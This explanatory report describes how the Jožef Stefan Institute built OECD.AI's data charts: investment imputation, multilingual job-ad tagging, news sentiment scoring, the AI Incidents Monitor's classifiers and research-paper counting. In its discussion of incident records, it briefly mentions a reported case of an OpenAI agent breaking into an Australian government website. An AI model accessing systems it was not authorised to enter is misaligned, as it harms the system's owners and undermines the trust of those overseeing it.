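# The Jožef Stefan Institute's data work for the OECD.AI Policy Observatory

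## How the institute came to build the observatory's charts

OECD.AI is a public website about artificial intelligence (AI) policy. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body through which mostly high-income countries compare statistics and policies, launched it on 27 February 2020 as the OECD AI Policy Observatory. Visitors can look up national AI strategies, read guidance for governments, and use interactive charts on AI research, news, jobs, investment and software. The charts are in a section that the OECD first called "Data from partners" and now calls "Live data". The Artificial Intelligence Laboratory of the Jožef Stefan Institute (JSI), a public research institute in Ljubljana, Slovenia, built the first of these charts, and for several years it built all of them.

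The observatory supports an earlier agreement, the OECD AI Principles, which the OECD countries adopted in May 2019. The Principles call for AI that benefits people and the planet, respects human rights, is transparent, works safely, and has someone accountable for it. According to *A platform to share and shape AI policies*, the OECD's brochure on the observatory, they were the first intergovernmental standard on AI and became the basis of principles that G20 leaders endorsed a month later. The Principles are general statements without targets or indicators, so a government that wanted to know how much AI research its universities produced, or whether AI specialists were leaving the country, needed figures from another source. The site plan in the brochure included a section for such figures, divided into "OECD metrics" and "partner metrics".

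### The laboratory's part in the launch

Dunja Mladenić heads the laboratory. Marko Grobelnik, a researcher there who in 2020 was also Slovenia's Digital Champion at the European Commission, spoke for it at the launch. The institute's researchers already had tools for processing text in bulk, including Event Registry, which groups news articles about the same event. In remarks the OECD published in *OECD.AI Policy Observatory launch brings experts together*, Grobelnik described the observatory as a use of AI on AI, with software that processes worldwide data streams about the technology and turns them into pictures policy makers can read. He later also worked on the OECD's tracking of AI incidents.

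Slovenia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gave a similar account in *Slovenia welcomes the launch of the OECD AI Policy Observatory*, writing that JSI's scientists had helped to prepare the launch through visualisation and the analytical software behind it. The ministry expected them to move on to data about enterprises, the labour market and skills. The ministry is not a neutral source on a Slovenian institute, but Desruelle, Delipetrev and colleagues (2020) also recorded the laboratory's involvement in *AI Watch 2019 Activity Report*. They worked at the European Commission's research centre, which was then setting up its own AI observatory.

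In its first methodological note, *OECD.AI data from partners* (2020), the OECD credits JSI's laboratory with developing the visualisations for all three data sources the note covers: the scientific publications database Microsoft Academic Graph (MAG), the professional network LinkedIn, and Event Registry. The note's file name is dated 19 February 2020, eight days before the launch, but the OECD last updated the text on 8 June, so it describes the charts as they stood a few months after the launch.

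### Who does what

Outside bodies supply the records, JSI processes them and draws the charts, and the OECD sets the categories and publishes the result. Many of the categories come directly from OECD policy work. JSI sorts papers and news under the individual AI Principles and 20 policy areas, such as health, tax and transport.

What counts as AI varies by source. LinkedIn's taxonomists sorted more than 35,000 skills into 249 groups, which the observatory adopted. LinkedIn therefore made the decision to count "data structures" and pandas, a general-purpose tool for handling tables of data, as AI skills. The observatory received job advertisements as short texts, and most of the classification happened afterwards.

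Neither the OECD nor JSI appears to have published an agreement, a contract or a budget for the work. The OECD writes on its *Partners* page that JSI's laboratory "provides live metrics", but does not state there how long the arrangement runs or who owns the software. It is also unclear from public documents whether JSI works for a fee, on research grants or at its own expense, and who has to keep a chart running when a supplier changes its data or withdraws.

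### From three sources to fifteen

On 1 February 2021, the OECD presented one batch of new charts at a conference session listed as its *Data highlight*, with Grobelnik on the programme. These charts covered the demand for AI skills, the migration of skilled people and women in AI research. Mladenić sat on a panel for another batch, on education, jobs and software, beside representatives of LinkedIn and the course directory Studyportals, as the Jozef Stefan Institute's *Dunja Mladenic at OECD panel at International Conference on AI in Work* records.

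The OECD's list of sources has grown. The 2021 web version of *OECD.AI data from partners* covers nine sources. An index from April 2023, which survives in the anonymous blog post *Hierarchy of skill categories AI* (2023), has twelve entries, and the 2026 index has fifteen, excluding the GDP and population figures that the charts use for scaling.

| Subject | June 2020 | 2021 | April 2023 | 2026 |
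|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Event Registry | Event Registry | Event Registry | Event Registry |
| Research | MAG | MAG, Scopus | MAG, Scopus | OpenAlex, Scopus |
| Jobs and skills | LinkedIn | LinkedIn, Adzuna | LinkedIn, Adzuna | LinkedIn |
| Investment | – | Preqin | Preqin | Preqin |
| Software | – | GitHub | GitHub | GitHub |
| Education | – | Coursera | Coursera, Studyportals | Studyportals |
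| Web searches | – | Google Trends | Google Trends | Google Trends |
| Programmers | – | – | Stack Overflow (forum and survey) | Stack Overflow (forum and survey) |
| AI models, datasets and their use | – | – | – | Hugging Face, AIKoD, Artificial Analysis, OpenRouter |
| Computing capacity | – | – | – | Oxford Innovation |

The sources Adzuna and Coursera are no longer in the 2026 index, and OpenAlex, an open publication database, has replaced MAG.

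The institute uses a separate data source for each stage of an innovation's development, an approach Grobelnik described in his January 2025 slides, *OECD AI Policy Framework & Some Thoughts on AI*. Researchers publish an idea, developers start projects and discuss it on forums, someone patents it, and founders set up companies around it. Investors, employers, universities and the press follow. Incidents then expose its weaknesses, and governments write policy. Grobelnik assumes that the ideas that will matter in five to ten years have already been published, so an observer of the early stages could spot them in time.

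One example in the slides complicates this, because Google's machine-learning software TensorFlow appeared first in the media, then in software projects, and later in research papers, patents and job advertisements. If the order varies that much, a rise at one stage is weak evidence about which stage comes next. The scheme also covers more than the published charts, since Grobelnik lists company registers and stock-market data among the sources and neither appears in any of the four lists above.

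### Venture capital: filling in missing amounts

Preqin, a private company, collects data on venture capital deals, in which investors buy stakes in young firms. It had records of about 170,000 such deals from 2012 to 2020, and 20,942 of them involved an AI firm. Mergers, add-ons and sales of existing shares between investors bring a start-up no new money, and leaving them out reduced the number of AI deals to 20,549.

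Preqin mostly decided which firms counted as AI firms. By value, 84% of the investment went to firms that Preqin's staff had labelled as AI by hand. Another 14% went to firms identified by an automatic search of company descriptions for terms such as "neural network" or "computer vision", and the remaining 2% went to firms that the OECD had labelled manually.

Many deals have no published amount; the share was 18% for US start-ups and 63% for Chinese ones. Where possible, the pipeline fills in a missing amount with the median for deals in the same country, year and funding stage. Suppose five such deals have published amounts of 2, 3, 5, 10 and 80 million dollars and a sixth has none. The median is 5 million and the mean is 20 million. The pipeline enters 5 million for the sixth deal, which raises the total from 100 to 105 million.

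These estimates raised the worldwide total by 7%, the US total by 5% and the Chinese total by 11%. The Chinese increase is surprisingly small, given that most amounts there are missing. Filling every gap would have multiplied the Chinese total by about 2.7 if the undisclosed deals had been as large on average as the disclosed ones. The increase was smaller partly because a few giant deals pull the mean far above the median. In 2025 the median AI deal was worth USD 5 million and the mean USD 35.8 million, according to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. The median is a sensible guess if investors mainly leave small deals undisclosed, but the charts understate Chinese investment if large deals in China also go undisclosed. Preqin's records are not enough to determine which is the case.

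Estimating where the money came from involves more guesswork. About 16% of the deals had no identified investor, and the pipeline spread their value across countries in the same proportions as the other deals. When several investors join one round, Preqin does not record how much each contributed, so the pipeline splits the sum equally. An American fund that put in 90 million and a French fund that put in 10 million would each be credited with 50 million.

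### Job advertisements: one vocabulary for many languages

The observatory used vacancies from Adzuna, a job-search site, to measure which AI skills employers wanted. It processed around 125,000 vacancies a week from 16 countries, each with a title and a short description, according to *Adzuna data*, the OECD's note on this source. Language was the obstacle, since employers in Poland and Brazil may ask for the same skill under different names.

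JSI solved the problem with its Wikifier, which Brank, Leban and Grobelnik described in 2017. It tags a text with the Wikipedia articles that fit its content. Wikipedia links articles on the same subject across languages, so a German advertisement for "maschinelles Lernen" and an English one for "machine learning" can receive the same tag. Each advertisement got up to ten of these tags, called concepts, ranked by PageRank, the method Google Search uses to judge a web page's importance from the links pointing to it. The pipeline removed generic concepts such as "business", which left about 800 in total.

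It then placed the concepts in a numerical space where related ones lie close together, added up each day's advertisements, and smoothed the result with a three-month moving average that gives recent days more weight. Statistical clustering produced 50 groups of skills, too many for a readable chart, and merging similar groups reduced them to 16. One is "Artificial intelligence", which has five subcategories, such as "Machine learning tools". Experts chose the names.

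The curves measure only part of the demand for AI workers, because advertisements show just the posts that employers are still trying to fill, which the OECD calls "residual" demand. The data also cover only IT occupations, so they include a hospital's advertisement for a software developer but not one for a radiologist who can work with AI. Some of the difference between, say, Britain and France may come from how jobs were classified. An Adzuna algorithm estimated the type of job in Britain and the United States, while elsewhere Adzuna relied on the recruiters' own labels.

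### What is known of JSI's role today

In its April 2023 index, the OECD still credited JSI's laboratory with the visualisations for every source listed. The 2026 index lists only the sources, with no credit for visualisations. In November 2025 the partners page still credited JSI with the live metrics, but that wording may be out of date. The page also named Microsoft Research as a data supplier, although the research charts had already moved to OpenAlex.

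*Preqin data*, the OECD's updated note on investment, is better evidence. The OECD revised it to include the 2024 definition of an AI system and search terms for generative AI, and still names JSI's laboratory as the one processing the data. Grobelnik's slides of January 2025 also link to a research chart on one of JSI's web servers, but the OECD does not mention JSI in its current notes on *OpenAlex* and *Stack Overflow*. JSI's work on the investment data is therefore reasonably well documented into the mid-2020s, but there is no public record of who maintains the other charts now.

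It is also unclear how current the live data are. In January 2026 the *Live data* page carried a notice that the section was "currently being updated" and might not show the most recent figures. A test version of the page had already carried the same notice in June 2025. It is unconfirmed whether the OECD has since removed it. At least one source stayed current. The OECD's February 2026 brief on venture capital used Preqin data from the observatory with an update date of 1 January 2026.

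### The OECD's standing warning

Since 2020 the OECD has attached a more general caution to the charts, and the wording has barely changed. The OECD warns that the sources and methods may differ from those in its own research, that results may therefore vary, and that "there remain definitional and other issues that can influence empirical results".

Estimates of "AI investment" can differ greatly depending on what they count. In its venture capital brief, the OECD puts worldwide investment in AI firms in 2023 at USD 123.6 billion. The same brief cites another OECD estimate, based on national accounts, that AI-related investment in the European Union alone may have reached EUR 294 billion that year. The first figure covers only stakes in young private companies, while the second includes internal spending by established companies and public bodies.

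In *Trends & data overview*, the OECD explains that work on a shared definition of AI and consistent ways to measure it is still under way. It publishes the charts in the meantime because policy makers need current evidence for the strategies they are writing now. It argues that timely trends are useful to them as long as the methods are open to inspection. This is a fair argument for using the charts to follow a trend, since a slightly wrong definition of AI distorts a trend little if the definition stays the same. It is a weaker argument for using them to determine a country's exact rank, or to compare a chart from 2021 with one from 2026, because the observatory changed both its main publication database and its definition of an AI system between those years.

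## Turning news articles into AI trends and incident counts

Event Registry was the only one of OECD.AI's three data sources at launch that came from JSI's own researchers. Leban, Fortuna, Brank and Grobelnik introduced it in a 2014 conference paper, *Event Registry: Learning about world events from news*, and it now operates as a commercial service. The observatory uses it to chart how much AI news appears on each policy subject, and in what tone. A separate tool, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), searches the same news for cases in which AI caused harm or could plausibly do so.

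### From article to chart

When a newspaper reports that a hospital is testing AI software on X-ray images, Event Registry collects the article and tags it with concepts such as "artificial intelligence" and "radiology". It groups the article with others about the same trial to form a news event. If 40 newspapers cover the trial, there is one event with 40 articles, so the size of an event is a rough measure of the attention it got.

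The OECD currently says this work draws on more than 150,000 news articles a day, but when it announced AIM, it said there were 150,000 news sources and over a million stories a day. The lower daily figure may cover only articles in English.

A keyword rule then sorts the articles by subject. According to the OECD's *Event Registry data*, each AI Principle and policy area has its own list of concepts. An article counts under a principle or policy area if it concerns AI and its title or abstract contains at least one concept from the corresponding list. The hospital story would count under health. It would also count under any other principle or policy area whose list includes "privacy" if the abstract mentions patients' privacy.

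The rule treats an article about a hospital that leaked patient records the same as one about a hospital that protected them. A rising curve for privacy therefore means that more AI articles mention privacy, which could be due to a scandal, a new law or a marketing campaign.

### What the sentiment score measures

Each article and event also has a sentiment score from VADER, an open-source program designed for social media posts. VADER contains a dictionary of words with scores between -1 (negative) and 1 (positive), plus some rules about context, such as that "very" strengthens the word after it and a negation reverses it. The pipeline applies VADER to the first five sentences of an article. Articles that score below -0.1 are labelled negative, those above 0.1 positive, and the rest neutral. The cut-offs are close to zero because news articles rarely score near either extreme.

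VADER scores only the words in an article, so a chart of positive and negative AI news does not measure attitudes to AI. The sentence "AI detects deadly cancer" would score well below -0.1 if the dictionary gave "deadly" a score of -0.6 and "cancer" -0.7, and had no entry for the other two words. If the next four sentences described the disease in similar terms, the article would count as negative news, although it reports a success for AI. A cheerful article about the launch of a camera that tracks office workers would probably count as positive.

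Researchers at Fordham University found a similar effect when they ran VADER on 3,494 AIM records for *Examining the Nature and Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (2026). Records on generative AI and on policy scored between +0.586 and +0.633, even though they came from a database of harms and risks. Records on self-driving vehicles scored -0.077, which is neutral under OECD.AI's cut-offs. The researchers scored titles, summaries and concept tags instead of the opening sentences of articles, so their exact scores do not apply to the observatory's charts.

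### AIM and its definitions

The OECD released a test version of AIM in 2023 to give policy makers evidence of the harm AI was doing. JSI's researchers say they designed and developed the system with the OECD. The OECD credits the system to its expert group on AI incidents, with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. These accounts are compatible, since *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists Grobelnik as one of the group's four co-chairs.

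Since May 2024 the OECD has defined an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, directly or indirectly. The harm can be:

- injury or damage to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- a violation of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

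An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. A self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is an incident, while the discovery of a fault that could cause such a collision is a hazard.

### The first classifier

Until November 2024, AIM used a model that analyzed one sentence at a time. One of the OECD's examples is a report that a Tesla on Autopilot crashed into a parked car and killed someone. Software, including JSI's Wikifier, first found the names in the sentence, such as "Tesla", "Autopilot" and the victim's name. The pipeline then marked each pair of names in the text. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, converted the marked sentence into numbers, and a final layer turned those into a probability that the pair was involved in an AI incident.

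The developers trained the model on 766 sentences about AI incidents and 996 about other things. They tested it on another 245 sentences about incidents and 94 about other things. Precision, the share of flagged sentences that were about incidents, was 89%. Recall, the share of sentences about incidents that the model flagged, was 90%.

These results are less impressive than they look because 245 of the 339 test sentences were incidents. A program that labelled every sentence as an incident would have had 72% precision and 100% recall. Based on its scores, the model found about 220 of the incidents and wrongly flagged about 27 of the 94 non-incidents, or roughly 29%.

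In ordinary news, incidents are rare. If 10 sentences out of 1,000 describe one, the model finds 9 of them at 90% recall. If it also wrongly flags 29% of the other 990, it produces 287 false alarms, and only 3% of the sentences it flags describe real incidents. The true percentage was probably much higher, because the developers had chosen non-incidents that resembled incidents, and most news is easier to rule out. But even a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about 10 false alarms for 9 real incidents. To keep precision near 90%, the model could wrongly flag only about one sentence in 1,000. The OECD reported no test on an ordinary day's news, so AIM's accuracy in those years is unknown.

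A second model classified the incidents it received, and it did worse. It chose the right severity level in 76% of test cases and the right type of harm, out of seven, in 57%. Charts from that period that split incidents by type of harm, such as financial or psychological, are therefore unreliable.

### JSI's results from 2024

JSI's Grobelnik, Massri and colleagues described the system while this first method was still in use, in *Pojavljanje incidentov ob uporabi Umetne Inteligence* (2024), a Slovenian conference paper on incidents in the use of AI. They counted 12,883 incidents and hazards by the end of August 2024, drawn from 70,612 news articles, or about five and a half articles per record. The paper acknowledges support from the OECD, Slovenia's digital ministry and the national research agency.

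They also tried the country filter on Slovenia and got two records. One was about the growth of Microsoft's carbon emissions. The researchers traced the link with Slovenia to a passing comparison in an article, which said that Microsoft's electricity use rivalled that of a small European country, "beating Slovenia easily". This mistake accounted for half of Slovenia's total. The same mistake would hardly affect the total for the United States, so country counts are least trustworthy where they are small.

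Grobelnik and colleagues present full automation as an advantage over human-edited databases. They suggest that future work could compare independent sources, detect fake news and add manual checks.

### Language models since November 2024

The current method, which the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes, replaced the sentence classifier with large language models from OpenAI. It has five steps:

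1. The pipeline retrieves news events with AI-related tags such as "machine learning" or "self-driving car", about 1,000 a day.
2. A small model, GPT-4o mini, discards events that seem unrelated to harm, on the basis of a summary. A larger one, GPT-4o, labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
3. The same models label each article in the event from its content, and the most common label wins. If the summary suggested an incident but two of three articles describe a hazard, the event becomes a hazard.
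4. Another model, o3-mini, writes the title and summary and fills in details such as the country and type of harm. It works from three articles by different outlets, which the pipeline picks by the outlets' rank in their own countries.
5. The pipeline converts the summary into a list of numbers, finds the ten existing records with the most similar numbers, and has o3-mini decide whether the new event belongs with any of them.

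The pipeline runs daily and adds articles to an event for four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to end up as a separate event, which affects stories that return to the news. For example, a record dated 10 November 2026 concerns an OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government website in June. The November news was that Australia would set up an AI regulator, but the record's explanation still classes it as an incident.

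The article vote should reduce errors caused by a misleading summary. But the OECD has not published precision or recall for the new method, so there is no measured improvement over the old one. Individual records show that errors remain. In October 2026 the OECD's AIM had two records, a day apart, about AI tools finding serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. One record's explanation classed the discovery as a hazard, and the other's classed it as an incident. The monitor also counted Ukrainian drone strikes on Russian data centres as an AI incident, although the AI systems there were the target and did not cause the damage.

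The hazard label is applied especially loosely. In June 2026 the OECD's list of hazards included a camera system that helps German lifeguards spot drowning swimmers and a student project in Mexico to prevent forest fires. The explanation for the fire project was that the system could plausibly lead to preventing harm, which is the opposite of what the definition requires. By the autumn the explanations referred to a separate class called "Beneficial Use", which does not appear in the published method. The OECD may have added it to exclude such cases.

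Warnings about AI can also count as hazards. On 2 December 2026, the front page showed nine records dated that day, and six were hazards according to their explanations. Five of those six reported a warning or advice from a public figure or agency, including Elon Musk's view that AI could wipe out humanity. One day is a small sample, but it shows that the number of hazards can rise because more people are talking about danger.

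### Ten a day or thirty?

On the same page, the OECD puts AIM's output at "around 10" incidents or hazards a day in a summary table and at 30 in a note below it. Both figures already appeared in OECD text from September 2025. Readers can check both figures against the running totals on AIM's front page, which the OECD updates as records arrive.

| Date of newest record | Total records | Average added per day since the row above |
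|---|---|---|
| 29 June 2026 | 16,133 | – |
| 22 October 2026 | 18,579 | 21 |
| 10 November 2026 | 18,935 | 19 |
| 27 November 2026 | 19,438 | 30 |
| 2 December 2026 | 19,565 | 25 |

The average for the whole period is 22 a day. Ten a day is clearly too low for the second half of 2026, and 30 a day matches only the busiest stretch. These are net figures, so they undercount additions if the OECD deleted or merged old records during the period.

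Such deletions probably explain why the total grew so slowly after August 2024. JSI counted 12,883 records at the end of that month, and by 29 June 2026 the total had grown by only 3,250, fewer than five a day. Even ten a day would have added more than 6,600. The OECD has been reclassifying records from before November 2024 with the new method, and it may have removed thousands of them. Subtracting an AIM total recorded in 2024 from one recorded in 2026 therefore does not give the number of new incidents.

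### More reports, but not a larger share

In the Fordham researchers' data, the average number of reports per month rose from 12.0 before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to 95.9 afterwards. They call this a 4.6-fold increase, but 95.9 is about eight times 12.0. Their collection is much smaller than the 12,883 records JSI had counted two months earlier, so it may not be representative of the database.

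AI news as a whole has grown too. In January 2026 developers of the monitor described incidents as a stable share of all AI events, and by December the OECD wrote on AIM's front page that the share had gone down. If AI events doubled from 500 to 1,000 a day while incidents and hazards rose from 15 to 20, the number of incidents and hazards would be up by a third, but their share would fall from 3% to 2%. The share usefully corrects for growing attention to AI, but it doesn't measure safety, because a wave of articles about AI companies' stock prices would lower it without preventing any harm.

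The same caution applies to *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026), in which the OECD sorts AIM's reports into 14 themes, among them synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. The OECD found that some themes' shares of coverage grew, some declined, and some came and went. A theme's share can decline while its number of reports goes up. If privacy went from 100 reports out of 1,000 to 150 out of 2,000, its share would drop from 10% to 7.5%.

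### Criticism of counting harm through the news

The main objection to AIM is that journalists decide what enters it. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, tested this with harm to workers. A search of AIM for the United States from January 2023 to August 2024 found 600 incidents that affected workers, with 6,744 news reports. Of these, 35% were "future threats", compared with 25% in the database as a whole. In arts and entertainment the figure was 70%, so a policy maker who looked up AI's effects on artists would mostly have found predictions.

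Ledford concludes that news-based trackers may over-represent some sectors and depend on how reporters frame the evidence. The data come from AIM's old classifier, so the percentages may be out of date, but the new method still starts from the news. The choice of outlets also affects which incidents AIM finds. In 2025 Perset and colleagues wrote that AIM identified reputable outlets by their Alexa traffic rank, a measure of website visits. Selecting outlets by popularity may miss those that investigate local problems, such as a faulty benefits system in a small town.

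When the OECD announced AIM, it called incidents in the media "only the tip of the iceberg", and it now describes them as a useful starting point. It also says that it does not verify the articles. To fill the gaps, it plans to let people submit incidents themselves, using a standard form with 29 criteria. Perset and colleagues expect these submissions to make the data "more reflective of real-world patterns". In September 2025 the OECD was still developing the submission process, and it also hoped to add court rulings and regulators' decisions.

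More sources would help with incidents that the press misses, but would do little about overcounting, in which a warning, a repeated story or a lifeguard's camera adds to the count. In June 2026 the OECD's front page described AIM as an "automated monitor of incidents and hazards from public sources". By October the OECD had changed this to "automated media discourse monitor", which is a more accurate description of what AIM counts.

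## Counting AI research papers by country

Research papers are easier to count than news events, because each one has a title, a date and named authors. The difficulty is deciding which papers are about AI and which country to credit. OECD.AI first took its papers from Microsoft Academic Graph (MAG), which Microsoft built by searching the web for scholarly work, and now takes them from OpenAlex. OECD.AI kept most of its counting rules when it switched, but not its quality measure.

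### Which papers count as AI

Microsoft's software detected the concepts in each paper and tagged it with fields of study. The software had arranged these fields into a taxonomy automatically, although people checked the top two levels against Wikipedia's topic categories. Microsoft adjusted the taxonomy every six months.

OECD.AI counts a paper as AI if one of its tags belongs to "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning". Papers on natural language processing, speech recognition or computer vision count only if they also belong to one of those two fields. OECD.AI therefore excludes a paper on reading handwriting if its only tag is "computer vision". The OECD calls the results "likely to be conservative".

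The AI Index (2021), an annual report from Stanford University, calls the OECD's definition "more liberal" than MAG's own, which required the tag "artificial intelligence" and so left out, for example, a biology paper that used machine learning. MAG's definition captured only 25% of the papers at the 2020 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, one of the main meetings in the field. The OECD's version should capture more, but the AI Index did not report how many, so the size of the OECD's undercount is unknown.

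### From author to country

The pipeline assigns papers to countries based on where their authors work. In 2020, an open database of research organisations called GRID supplied locations for 72% of the institutions in MAG, and the observatory's team matched the rest by hand. Papers from international organisations went into a separate category. Otherwise, every paper from the World Health Organization, which is based in Geneva, would have counted towards Switzerland's total.

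For multinational companies, the team instead credited every paper to the country of the headquarters, wherever the research took place. A paper from Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing would count as American. *OECD.AI data from partners* introduces this rule with the words "following the same logic", but the two rules have opposite effects. Crediting the headquarters makes sense for measuring which countries' companies control the research, but it misleads a government that wants to know where AI researchers work, because countries that host many foreign laboratories look weaker than they are.

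The OECD's current methodological note, *OpenAlex*, does not include the headquarters rule, and it is unclear whether the observatory still applies it. If the observatory dropped the rule, that change alone moved papers from foreign laboratories to a different country in the charts.

### Dividing the credit

There are different ways to count a paper with authors in several countries. In the OECD's example, four of the paper's six authors are at American institutions, one is at a Chinese institution and one is at a French one.

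| Method | US | China | France | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw count | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Fractional count by author (OECD.AI) | 4/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Equal split by country (AI Index, MAG data) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

The raw count includes the paper three times, once for each country, which favours countries whose researchers often publish with colleagues abroad. OECD.AI offers it alongside the fractional count. An equal split between the three countries also adds up to one paper, but it gives the United States half as much credit as the OECD's method does, and China and France twice as much. Two studies that both avoid double counting can therefore credit countries differently for the same papers.

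Users can also divide the number of papers by population, but only for countries with at least one million people. That excludes two OECD members, Iceland and Luxembourg.

Collaborations follow a simpler rule, with each paper adding one for every pair of countries among its authors. The six-author paper adds one each to US–China, US–France and China–France, whether the four Americans work at one university or four. A paper with authors in ten countries adds 45 collaborations, so a few very large projects can noticeably raise the totals. The OECD also warns that researchers with two employers inflate the figures, because one person with posts in Paris and Montreal can make a paper look like a collaboration between France and Canada.

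### Sorting papers by AI Principle

In 2020 the observatory also sorted papers by the AI Principle they dealt with, such as transparency or accountability. The developers drew up a list of keywords for each Principle, marked each keyword as having high or standard relevance, and scored every AI paper:

*Score = high-relevance keywords + 0.3 × standard keywords + two cosine similarities*

Cosine similarity measures how alike two texts are after software has turned each into a list of numbers. It is 1 when the lists have the same proportions and close to 0 when the texts have almost nothing in common. The paper was compared once with the keyword list and once with the OECD's practical guidance on the Principle. Together the two similarities could add at most 2, whereas the keyword count had no fixed upper limit.

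Suppose one paper's title and abstract contain four high-relevance and five standard keywords but otherwise have little to do with the Principle, so its two similarities are 0.2 each. It scores 4 + 1.5 + 0.4 = 5.9. A second paper discusses the Principle throughout in different words, with one high-relevance keyword and similarities of 0.8 and 0.7. It scores 2.5, and even two perfect similarities would only raise that to 3. Long abstracts also have an advantage because the formula does not adjust for length.

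The developers used this score to select the top 10,000 papers for each Principle, not to make the final classification. They used these papers to train a classifier by active learning, in which a person labels examples selected by the program. That person could reject the first paper in the example. But if the second paper never reached the top 10,000, the classifier could not learn from it, and would have had few examples of authors discussing a Principle without the usual vocabulary. The OECD did not publish the classifier's accuracy in its note, and the current note no longer mentions a classification by Principle.

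Papers are still sorted by policy area, and one matching topic is enough to place a paper in an area, as it is for news. The current note also lists terms for research on AI computing, including "computer graphics", so an AI paper on animating cartoon characters could count as research on computing capacity.

### From MAG to OpenAlex

Microsoft discontinued MAG, and OpenAlex took over its final dataset in 2021, according to OpenAlex's *How it's built*. OpenAlex has since added records from publishers' registries, preprint servers and thousands of university repositories. The OECD says the collection contains more than 245 million publications.

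OpenAlex started from MAG's records, so the older parts of the charts did not have to be rebuilt from scratch. They can still change, because OpenAlex uses its own software to merge duplicates, tell authors with similar names apart and assign subjects, and OpenAlex writes that this pipeline "changes frequently". A chart downloaded next year could therefore show a different figure for 2010.

The amount of data from OpenAlex dropped in 2024. The OECD attributes this to changes in how OpenAlex processed and collected records, and describes most of them as one-time shifts or temporary breaks. A dip in 2024 may therefore reflect fewer records rather than less research. Countries' shares would be unaffected if the drop hit all countries equally, but the OECD does not give the size of the drop, overall or by country.

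### What makes a paper "high quality"

With MAG, the observatory ranked papers by saliency, a measure similar to PageRank. A citation from an important paper raised a paper's saliency more than a citation from an obscure one. Saliency also depended on the standing of the paper's authors, their institutions and the journal, and it fell if other researchers stopped citing the paper. This made the ranking hard to manipulate but gave papers from famous universities an advantage.

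For OpenAlex, the OECD uses a formula that treats all citations alike:

*Quality score = citations ÷ (upcoming year − year of publication)*

In 2026, a 2023 paper with 12 citations scores 3, because its citations are divided by the four years from 2023 to the upcoming year, 2027. The OECD labels papers that score up to 0.828 as low quality, those above 0.946 as high, and those in between as medium. It set these cut-offs at the first and third "quantile" of a distribution. If that means quartiles of the scores of individual papers, half of all papers should be medium.

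Applied literally, the cut-offs would make almost no paper medium, because citations come in whole numbers. These are the citations a paper would need in 2026:

| Year of publication | Divide by | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 | 0 | impossible | 1 or more |
| 2025 | 2 | 0–1 | impossible | 2 or more |
| 2022 | 5 | 0–4 | impossible | 5 or more |
| 2021 | 6 | 0–4 | 5 | 6 or more |
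| 2017 | 10 | 0–8 | 9 | 10 or more |

By this formula, a paper can be rated medium quality only once the divisor reaches six, which happened to papers from 2021 at the start of 2026. With a divisor of five, four citations give a score of 0.8, which is too low, and five give 1, which is too high. Ratings would also change at New Year, even with no new citations. A 2025 paper with one citation would have been rated high quality on 31 December 2025, with a score of 1, and low quality the next day, with a score of 0.5.

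The charts may not work this way. The OECD says it also calculated the average number of citations per year in AI and normalised it with the same formula. It does not say whether the cut-offs apply to a paper's plain score or to one adjusted by that average. Without the full calculation, outsiders cannot tell what "high quality" means in the charts.

The citation data are another weakness. *An analysis of the suitability of OpenAlex for bibliometric analyses* (2024) found that OpenAlex had fewer references, and therefore fewer citations, than Elsevier's Scopus database. The OECD calls citations "by no means a perfect measure" of quality.

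### Papers without a country

The largest known gap is in author affiliations, which the OECD reports having for about 51% of AI papers. It gave this figure for MAG in 2020 and now gives it for OpenAlex. Two databases with different methods are unlikely to have the same coverage years apart, so the OECD probably copied the number from the old note, and the real figure for AI papers in OpenAlex is unknown.

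*Global Science Sustains U.S. Innovation* (2026) found country information for 56% of all papers in OpenAlex. The share was 70% for papers linked to a later patent, and 95% for those on the shortest citation paths between research funded by the US National Science Foundation and a patent.

Uneven gaps in affiliation data can distort a comparison between countries. Suppose two countries each publish 1,000 AI papers, and the database has affiliations for 70% of the first country's papers and 35% of the second's. The chart would show 700 papers for the first and 350 for the second, so the second country would appear to have produced a third of their combined papers when it produced half. If its coverage later improved to 70%, its apparent share would rise to half even if it had published no more papers.

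Figures for individual universities need even more caution. *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (2026) looked at top-tier journals, where records ought to be good, but found affiliations less precise in OpenAlex than in Scopus. Some papers had no affiliation text. The two databases also differed on which hospitals and shared research centres belong to which institution.

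OECD.AI has a separate set of charts based on Scopus. OECD economists Russo, Mollins and Rispal used its data on fractional publications per million people in the AI chapter of the OECD's 2026 survey of Slovenia, and found Slovenia above the OECD average.

### The OECD definition in the AI Index

The AI Index used MAG data with MAG's narrow definition in its main chapters. In an appendix, it repeated the charts for journals, conferences and patents using the "OECD definition" and found the overall trends "very similar". The two projects were connected through Jack Clark, one of the AI Index's two directors, who listed the OECD as an affiliation.

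This is good evidence that the choice between those two definitions matters little for trends. It does not test JSI's processing, because Microsoft researchers prepared the MAG data for the AI Index and split the credit by country. They reported that about 30% of journal and conference papers lacked a country. Only 8% of AI patent records for 2020 had a country, so the AI Index left its patent charts by country out of the main report.

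### China's rise in the OECD.AI data

*Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) takes fractional shares by country from files that anyone can download from OECD.AI. The OECD lists the study in *OECD.AI in academic journals and papers*. The study's figures for China cover only the mainland, and its EU figures exclude the United Kingdom in every year.

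| Share of the world's AI papers (%) | China | United States | EU27 | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 4.9 | 27.6 | 29.5 | 1.1 |
| 2005 | 18.3 | 22.9 | 22.3 | 1.6 |
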